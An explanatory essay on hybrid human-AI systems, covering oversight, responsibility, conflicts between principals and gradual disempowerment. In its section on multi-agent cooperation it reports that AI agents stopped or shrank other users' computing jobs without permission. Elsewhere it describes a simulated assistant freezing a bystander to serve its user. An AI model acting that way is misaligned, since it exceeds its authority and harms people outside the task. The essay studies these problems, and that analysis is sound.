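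One way to amplify supervision is to have AI systems debate each other while a person judges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this may not work, because existing methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten AI reviewers share a blind spot, their agreement is little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion. Amplification can also reduce the human influence it should protect. A supervisor who reads an AI's summary of another AI's behavior relies on AI for both the work and the description of it, so someone would need to test whether her judgment still affects the result.

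### Who is responsible for the outcome

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains them, the first condition, tracking, means that the system's behavior responds to the human's reasons. The second, tracing, means that the behavior leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

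The experiment with the discharge table tests tracking. If an empty home is a good reason to keep a patient but hardly affects the outcome, the system is not tracking that reason. Tracing requires the doctor to have understood what she approved, as well as having put her name on it. A system can meet one condition without the other. For example, a hospital board may fully understand a fixed rule about readmission risk, so the rule's results trace back to the board, even though the rule ignores reasons the board would have cared about.

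When tracing fails, people may still blame whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A doctor with 40 approval screens to review is in this position.

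Large systems may not fit the usual ideas of individual or group responsibility. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues set out these ideas in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*. An individual is responsible for an outcome if she caused it, knew what it would involve and could reasonably have acted otherwise. A group is responsible if its members see themselves as a group, intend the outcome together and all contribute to it. Suppose a patient is harmed by the way discharge software, a bed-planning system and several departments interact. If nobody foresaw this, no individual meets the conditions. The staff don't meet the group conditions either, because they didn't intend the harm together and may not see themselves as one group.

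Lyreskog and colleagues propose a relational account, in which responsibility is something one person owes to another. The account gives more weight to duties to improve the system than to blame for what has already happened. This makes it more useful to a hospital trying to prevent accidents than to a family who wants someone to answer for one. The argument also applies only to systems that are this complex. On a ward with one doctor and one discharge assistant, an investigator can find out who set the risk limit and who gave the doctor 40 screens to review.

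Lawmakers can assign some duties in advance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system.

These requirements are sensible, but the physicians in Pakistan had most of what Article 14 requires. They had learned about the AI's limits and were free to disregard its advice, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The power to override the AI guarantees only that a person can change the outcome if they decide to. Regulators could ask for more direct evidence, such as how many planted errors overseers catch under normal working conditions.

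*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as more a problem of organization than of interfaces. A clear warning on the screen helps little if the doctor has ten seconds to read it. The paper distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who step in when something looks wrong, and people who set objectives and review overall results. It notes that all three arrangements were meant for a classifier that gives its output to a human, whereas an AI agent may already have acted by the time anyone looks.

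### Whether better design can preserve influence

Advocates of hybrid intelligence can reply that these studies mostly tested poor designs. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that researchers can detect loss of skill and the transfer of authority to machines only by studying the joint system, and that designers can then set requirements to prevent them.

*Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence* (Koon, 2025) describes what such a design might look like. Sean Koon, a physician in California, wants AI to be "preconclusive", meaning that it offers information and ways of reasoning but leaves the conclusion to the person. A discharge assistant of this kind might ask the doctor what could go wrong at home, or present the case for the opposite decision. Koon hopes that people will learn to reason better this way and keep the ability when they work without AI. He also points out that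 human reasoning is often hasty and biased, so preserving a person's influence is not enough unless her judgment also improves. His paper is a proposal and includes no trial.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial tested whether people learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to find more polyps with the software and to keep that gain without it. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it. Afterwards they still found polyps more often than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Some of these doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. The trial is also a weak test of Koon's idea, because the software only marks polyps and does not teach. Still, it shows that a person can work with a helpful AI for months without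 clearly learning from it.

More evidence supports better interfaces. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

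That is a useful gain, but it is unclear whether the physicians gained influence. The rating for each case was an average from three other AI models. A physician who saw a red light may have thought harder about the case, or she may have trusted the three models instead of the one. Qazi and colleagues present the result as a way to preserve clinical judgment. Supporting that claim would require a further trial that includes some cases in which the traffic light is wrong.

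Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer avoids this problem, because no second machine tells them what to trust. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces overreliance. Deciding first also leaves a record of what people thought independently, which an evaluator needs to measure their influence. But they have to do the whole task themselves, so much of the time that AI could save is lost.

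According to *Trusting the Tool*, explaining an AI's answer can increase overreliance, but reduces it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an older trial reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7 percent of the time without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The form of the explanation also mattered in an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps radiologists can spot a faulty step in an argument more easily than a wrong diagnosis in a plausible list.

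Regular practice without AI, another possible remedy, may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study already worked without AI on some days, and they found fewer adenomas on those days. Practice may have to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The existing trials are short, and none of them measures all three ways of losing influence together. A better experiment would assign hospital departments at random to work for at least a year in one of three ways:

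- Without AI
- With AI recommendations that doctors accept or reject
- With a hybrid design in which doctors judge first, discuss the case with the AI and get feedback on their errors

Before, during and after that year, researchers would give the doctors simulated cases, so that planted errors could not harm patients. In some, they would reverse the AI's advice, and in others they would change a fact that only the doctor could discover. They would also test the doctors without AI and compare their judgments with those of doctors in the departments that never had it. These tests would check for automation bias, loss of skill and drift.

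Such an experiment is feasible but large. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, researchers would need about 820 examinations in each group if all of them were independent. They would need more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

If, after a year, doctors in the hybrid departments still changed outcomes for good reasons of their own and performed as well without AI as doctors who had never used it, the hybrid intelligence reply would be correct for that kind of work. If their influence shrank about as much as that of doctors who only accept or reject the AI's suggestions, better teamwork would not be enough to preserve it. Hospitals would then have to rely on people's influence elsewhere, such as when a board sets the discharge limit or decides whether to use the software at all.

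## Whose goals the joint system serves

Even a doctor with influence over a joint system may not use it for her patients' benefit, because the hospital that employs her may want to free up the bed. A joint system can be collaborative, adaptive and explainable and still serve the wrong people, because the term "hybrid intelligence" doesn't specify which human it means. In practice, the human is whoever works with the AI, or that person's employer, while the people affected by the results may have no part in the system. The criteria of Dellermann and colleagues, as worded by the research center in Aarhus, require people and AI to pursue a system-level goal but set no condition on who chooses that goal or who benefits from it.

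### A claims handler and an AI

Suppose a woman's kitchen floods and her insurance policy entitles her to $20,000, though she doesn't know the exact figure. The insurer's claims handler works with an AI trained on thousands of earlier settlements. On the phone, the handler notices that she is exhausted and needs money for repairs this week, and he adds this to the file. The AI then estimates an 80 percent chance that she will accept $12,000. If she refuses, the insurer will have to pay the full $20,000, plus $3,000 for handling the dispute. The low offer therefore costs the insurer an average of 0.8 × 12,000 + 0.2 × 23,000 = $14,200, which is $5,800 less than paying the full claim immediately, and the claimant loses an average of $6,400.

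This is excellent teamwork. The handler alone would have offered more, and the AI alone wouldn't have known how urgently she needs the money. The AI learns from the handler's corrections and can explain why it suggests $12,000 rather than $15,000. The handler understands the offer and could change it. Even empathy, a strength researchers credit to people, helps, because the handler uses it to recognize how tired she is. Akata and colleagues might refuse to call this hybrid intelligence, since their definition includes ethical, legal and societal considerations. But they also want users to express their norms to the system while it runs, and the user here is the handler.

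Deliberate misuse is the extreme case, since a criminal and an AI that cooperate well are an effective joint system too.

LaCroix explains why the usual improvements wouldn't help the claimant. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when someone delegates work to an agent who has other interests or knows things she doesn't. With AI, he argues, misalignment can arise along three axes:

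- Objectives: the goal in the software differs from what the principal really wants.
- Information: the principal can't observe, understand or verify what the software does.
- Principals: the people with a stake in the system want different things, and the system serves some of them at the expense of others.

Progress along one axis doesn't guarantee progress along another. The insurer could improve its claims desk along each of them:

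| Axis | Improvement | Effect on the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The AI minimizes costs over ten years, not only this month's payments | Better offers if unhappy customers would leave, otherwise none |
| Information | The handler can inspect every step behind an offer | None, and he now knows even more than she does |
| Principals | Claimants help decide which facts the AI may use | The AI may no longer look for signs that she is desperate |

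LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software predicts where crime will occur. The software is trained on arrest records, which partly reflect where officers were sent. Police then send more officers to the same neighborhoods and make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. A poor proxy for crime becomes a conflict between principals, because the residents bear the consequences and have the least access to anyone who could correct the model. Adding principals can also make the objective harder to specify, since the software then has to satisfy people who want different things.

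He divides the people involved into "shareholders", who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The two groups often overlap, and he expects the worst misalignment where they don't. He also criticizes the common division of alignment into a technical and a normative half, because in his view both halves concern only the objective. This criticism is too harsh on Gabriel and Ghazavi, whose normative half includes who has the right to decide, but it is fairer to the field as a whole. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. They add that researchers hardly address whose values an AI should follow, though their sample probably misses much of the recent work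 on this question.

### When perfect service makes the harm certain

The assistance game makes the problem easy to calculate. In the earlier example, booking a train ticket was worth +10 to the assistant's user if she wanted it and −20 if she didn't, and asking her first cost her 1. Now suppose that the ticket is for the last seat on the last train and another traveler loses 20 if he doesn't get it. The assistant still considers only its user:

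| Chance that she wants the ticket | What the assistant does | Her average result | His average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Asks | +5 | −12 | −7 |
| 90% | Asks | +8 | −18 | −10 |
| 100% | Books | +10 | −20 | −10 |

He has some chance of getting the seat while the assistant is unsure what she wants, but he is certain to lose it once the assistant has learned her goal perfectly. Everything that makes the assistant better at serving her, such as good questions and accurate inferences, lowers his chance.

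Her goal might include concern for other people. If she counts each unit of his loss as w units of her own, the ticket is worth 10 − 20w to her, so she would give it up only if w were more than 0.5. His protection then depends on her generosity, and she may never learn that he exists.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) studied this effect in a simulation. A user and a bystander each try to reach goals on a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and walls in the way, and an AI assistant learns to help the user. They measured the bystander's influence over what happens to him as the mutual information between his actions and his situation three steps later. For example, if he has four equally likely moves and each takes him to a different square, his choice carries two bits of information about where he ends up, but it carries none if he can't move at all.

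They trained two kinds of assistant. One tried to maximize the user's influence in the same sense, which amounts to keeping her options open. The other inferred her goal and acted on it. For each combination of assistant and abilities, they generated 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Keeps the user's options open | Infers the user's goal |
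|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any drop in the bystander's influence, so even an assistant with no systematic effect on him would lower it in about half the layouts. The figures near 50 percent are therefore weak evidence of harm, but the 96 percent figure is too high to explain this way. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when he tried to move near her, probably because his movements interfered with what it was trying to do for her. The other assistant had the same power but seldom had a reason to use it. The harm therefore depended on the assistant's objective as well as its abilities, and the assistant that followed the user's particular goal caused more of it.

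In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's influence. Among the layouts where the one-sided assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new assistant raised it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers chose equal weights but acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favor. With a weight of 0.6 on the user and 0.4 on the traveler, the booking assistant would compare 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.4 × 20 = 8 and leave the traveler the seat, while with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it would compare 7 with 6 and book the seat.

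### Asking the people affected

Designers can try to find the right weights by asking people. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe value sensitive design, an approach from the early 1990s that builds values into a technology during its development. Its methods include stakeholder analysis and citizen consultation, which give a voice to people the technology would significantly affect. Gabriel and Ghazavi recommend starting early, when designers can still decide not to build the technology.

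Researchers in hybrid intelligence have tried to work out the values of large numbers of people. Liscio (2023) describes three steps: identify the values that matter in a situation, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the rankings. He argues that computers can't do this alone, because people find it hard to reason about their values and often aren't aware of them, so they need help to reflect. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* also describes hybrid intelligence as instrumental to the task. On this view, people and AI would work together to find out which goals their joint systems should have.

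In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) worked on the second step with data from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that wanted residents to help shape its energy policy. In the spring of 2020, each of 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policy options, which the organizers had developed with 45 citizens. Participants could then explain their choices in writing.

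People's choices alone may not reveal their values. Someone who gives her points to solar subsidies may care about the climate, or she may want a lower electricity bill. If her explanation mentions only the bill, her choice and explanation conflict. Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating each person's values and checked them against the judgment of human evaluators. The estimates improved when the method resolved such conflicts by giving priority to people's stated reasons. The researchers also tested a strategy in which an AI first questions the participants whose points and explanations disagree most. It did about as well as standard methods for choosing which texts to label.

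This work is useful because a council that knows why residents support a policy can design a better one. But 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no written reason, so the method has less information about more than a third of them. The study also leaves the third step, combining people's values, to future work.

The way people's answers are combined can change the outcome even when everyone has answered honestly. Suppose one claims policy would benefit three groups by 9, 8 and 1, and another would benefit each of them by 5. The first has the larger total, 18 against 15, but the second is better for the worst-off group, which gets 5 instead of 1. Both ways of combining the numbers have respectable defenders, and no amount of data about the groups can settle which one to use.

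Pluralistic alignment is meant to avoid combining values too early. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings, which tends to favor what raters like on average and erases legitimate disagreement. LaCroix describes several alternatives. Jury learning models individual evaluators and keeps their judgments separate. The "Habermas Machine" imitates a democratic discussion in which people propose and revise competing views. Other systems present a range of acceptable viewpoints instead of a single best answer.

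These methods suit a chatbot that answers a question about politics, because it can present several views, but an insurer has to pay a particular sum. If three appraisers value the flood damage at $20,000, $18,000 and $12,000, the software can show all three figures instead of the average of $16,667. That would help the claimant by showing her that the amount is open to dispute, but it would not determine her payment.

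### The limits of voting

Voting seems a natural way to turn many opinions into one decision. Suppose the insurer lets three groups decide how its software should treat doubtful claims. Option A is to pay them at once, B is to have a person investigate, and C is to refuse them unless the claimant supplies proof.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | A | B | C |
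| Other policyholders | B | C | A |
| The insurer's managers | C | A | B |

Each ranking is reasonable. Claimants want their money, and the other policyholders want to keep fraud and premiums down. The managers would most like to refuse the claim, but they would rather pay it than fund an investigation that may cost more than the claim.

Claimants and managers prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Claimants and the other policyholders prefer B to C, so B beats C. But the other policyholders and the managers prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whatever the insurer chooses, two of the three groups would prefer another option. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because every option gets three points.

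The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. They give power to whoever chooses the order of the votes. If the groups first vote between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. An insurer that chooses the order could therefore get its first choice through a procedure that looks democratic.

If three voters ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, would produce a voting cycle. Voting can therefore often settle a question, but a designer can't assume that the affected people have a collective preference for the machine to learn.

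People may also have a reason to hide what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people with different goals. When there is only one person, the machine's goal is the same as hers, so she gains by teaching it honestly. When there are several, the machine serves some combination of their goals, and each person can try to shift that combination toward her own.

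Suppose Anna and Ben each divide ten points between two options, X and Y, and the machine picks the option with the higher total. Anna honestly gives X 6 points and Y 4, while Ben gives X 3 and Y 7. Y wins by 11 to 9. If Anna instead gives all ten points to X, X wins by 13 to 7. Ben can exaggerate too, and the totals then reflect each person's willingness to exaggerate as well as their preferences.

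Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem from voting theory to show that this is a general problem. When people care much less about what they do while teaching the machine than about what it does afterwards, the only predictable rules that avoid strategic behavior are those that allow just two possible outcomes and those that let one person decide. In a simulation where two people taught a robot by demonstration, one of them did best by demonstrating honestly when their goals were similar, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the other person cared about something quite different.

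There is a way around the theorem if people lose enough by lying. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider people who first do some of the work themselves, and so earn part of the reward by their own actions. Someone who acts against her real preferences to mislead the machine gives up some of that reward. If people earn a large enough share of the reward this way, the machine can learn what they want from their work.

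This could work for a team whose members all use the same robot, but it offers little to affected people, who by definition aren't part of the joint system. The woman with the flooded kitchen does none of the insurer's work, so the insurer can't learn her preferences by watching her do it.

### Agents with a duty of loyalty

Another reply is to let the law decide whom an AI serves. Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve and may not secretly work for someone else. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on AI agents.

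A duty of loyalty requires an identifiable principal. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law of agency treats every relationship as a pair of one principal and one agent, even inside large organizations. But the company that trained an AI agent's model, the company that hosts it, the makers of its tools and the user all shape the agent's behavior, so there is no "single locus of loyalty". Even a single user may not be a single principal. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) argues that the basic challenge is to determine which principal a faithful agent serves, because one person can want conflicting things. For example, Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, but later ordered some.

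Lawmakers could deal with part of this by naming the user as the principal. A duty of loyalty would then forbid the maker of the claimant's AI adviser from taking a commission from the insurer for every quick settlement.

But the same duty of loyalty would bind the insurer's AI to the insurer. A loyal booking assistant takes the last seat for its user. Human professions limit what an agent may do for a client. A lawyer, for example, can't lie to the court, even when it would help the client. A rule against exploiting the claimant's exhaustion would protect her more than any amount of loyalty in the insurer's software.

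A woman filing an insurance claim could also get a loyal agent of her own. Her agent would then negotiate with the insurer's, and the outcome would depend partly on how good each agent was. An insurer that settles thousands of claims can afford a better agent than she can.

### When everyone has an agent

If every person had a loyal agent, everyone would be represented, but the agents would still have to deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't act according to its own principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents don't work well together. Agents can fail to cooperate even when each one follows its principal's preferences.

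Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested current AI agents in four simulated settings where several users depend on something they share:

- 4 to 16 researchers want jobs done overnight on a computing budget too small for all of them.
- Four programmers want their fixes included in a software release before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is already full, so someone with a routine appointment has to move.
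- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food together or book a trip, and one of them has a special request.

The researchers compared a team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Setting | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
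| Software release | Value of included fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Group order or trip | Special request honored | About half the coordinator's rate | |

The other models mostly showed the same pattern, though the reasons differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents did nothing once the team was large. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. The agent had the request in view when it committed the group in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other and relied on the shared calendar and patient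 notes.

Simple changes removed much of the gap. The researchers told every agent in the clinic team to book urgent patients for the same day, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The team's success rate then rose to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's. For group orders, the researchers reran episodes that had failed. In reruns with Opus 5, the agent honored the request 73 percent of the time when the software blocked an order until the agent had read all its messages, compared with 46 percent without this change.

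These are failures of cooperation that designers can fix, which supports the argument for joint systems. But no real people took part, and the measures of success depend on a choice about whose goals count. In the computing task, the researchers gave each job a value and calculated the best plan from those values, though the users had never agreed that one person's work mattered more than another's. In the software release, the team reached 97 percent of the best possible value after the agents learned the release manager's order of priorities and a lead agent dropped the last fix. Following the release manager's priorities works where everyone accepts the manager's authority.

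A good group result can also hide unfair treatment of individual users. In the computing task, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes where this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. A user whose job was stopped would be right to complain, even though the group got more done.

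### Gradual disempowerment

The same question arises for a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying. They also do so simply because the systems need human work and thought.
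3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, for instance when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. In the end, people may be unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

An insurer currently needs people to handle its claims, and some of them will refuse to cheat an exhausted claimant or will tell a journalist about it. This is a safeguard, though few people think of it as one because it has always been there. Kulveit and colleagues note that harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers. They conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent humans from gradually losing power.

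The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* give the most direct reply to the worry that people could lose power even if AI is aligned. They argue that even if people no longer earn wages, some will still own the companies and machines, and AI can invest their money for them. Governments could also heavily tax any wages AI systems earned. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Their author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

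Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of US output goes to labor. Suppose that of every 100 units an economy produces, 60 go to wages and 40 to owners. If AI triples output and wages disappear, the owners receive 300. Total income has tripled, but a family that lived on wages has none. A 20 percent tax on the owners' income would raise 60 units, enough to replace all the lost wages.

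So the money would exist, but it is disputed whether anyone would have to share it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens think. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He also objects that they describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, when people usually organize and fight if a technology threatens them.

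Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely, but the resistance may still fail, particularly if people have already lost the ability to strike. The reply in the notes is also less reassuring than it seems. If AI faithfully serves a small group of owners, humanity may not be disempowered, but everyone else would be in the position of claimants at the insurer's claims desk, on a larger scale. The notes accept that this is a real danger.

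### A question of governance

LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a matter of governance. Nobody can solve it permanently, because a system that is well aligned for one principal may be badly aligned for another. The useful questions are whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Institutions have to keep answering them as technology and people's values change. LaCroix links different institutions to each axis. Regulators, review boards and liability law can restrict the objectives a company may pursue. Audits and incident-reporting duties spread information. Public consultation and democratic oversight can change whose interests count.

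He expects alignment to get harder as models become more general, spread to more areas of life and affect more kinds of people. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to its narrow task and few principals. But conflict can arise even over a narrow task, as it does with the insurer's software, which does only one thing and has an objective that is easy to write down.

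An alternative to LaCroix's view is that people who disagree about values can still agree on a fair procedure. The three groups in the voting example might agree in advance to settle any cycle by drawing lots. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can still produce a poor objective that nobody can check, and that powerful participants will influence the procedure. These are good reasons to combine fair procedures with other measures, but fair procedures remain the most promising approach to conflicts between principals, since the parties are unlikely to agree on anything else.

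LaCroix also holds that for complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle, because any measure would be another imperfect proxy. That seems too pessimistic. Independent assessors could reexamine a random sample of the insurer's settlements and calculate what each claimant should have received. This would not measure everything that matters to claimants, but it would very likely reveal an average shortfall of $6,400.

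### What joint-system design can still do

The strongest case for designing joint systems is that no test of the AI alone would reveal the fault at the claims desk. The same model could help the claimant get the full $20,000 if it worked with her lawyer. The misalignment lies in the joint system, specifically in who works with the model, what they reward it for and whom they leave out.

Designers also have to put governance decisions into practice. A rule requiring fair claims handling changes nothing until someone specifies what the AI may predict, what the handler sees and what the claimant can challenge. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes research on methods for this kind of work. The methods would detect when the norms of a system of people and machines no longer fit its members' values, and then refine the norms.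 They would also influence the members' values, which is more dangerous, since an insurer could restore the fit by persuading claimants to expect less.

A better design for the claims desk might make the claimant part of the joint system instead of its target. The AI's estimate would exclude information about the claimant's exhaustion. The claimant would see the appraisers' separate figures and the same explanation of the offer as the handler, and could question both before accepting. The insurer would stop rewarding handlers for low settlements. When the policy is unclear and the decision involves a hard choice, the AI would flag it for a panel that includes policyholders.

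None of this is technically difficult. But each low offer saves the insurer an average of $5,800, so the insurer has little reason to change the design unless a regulator, a court or its customers force it to.
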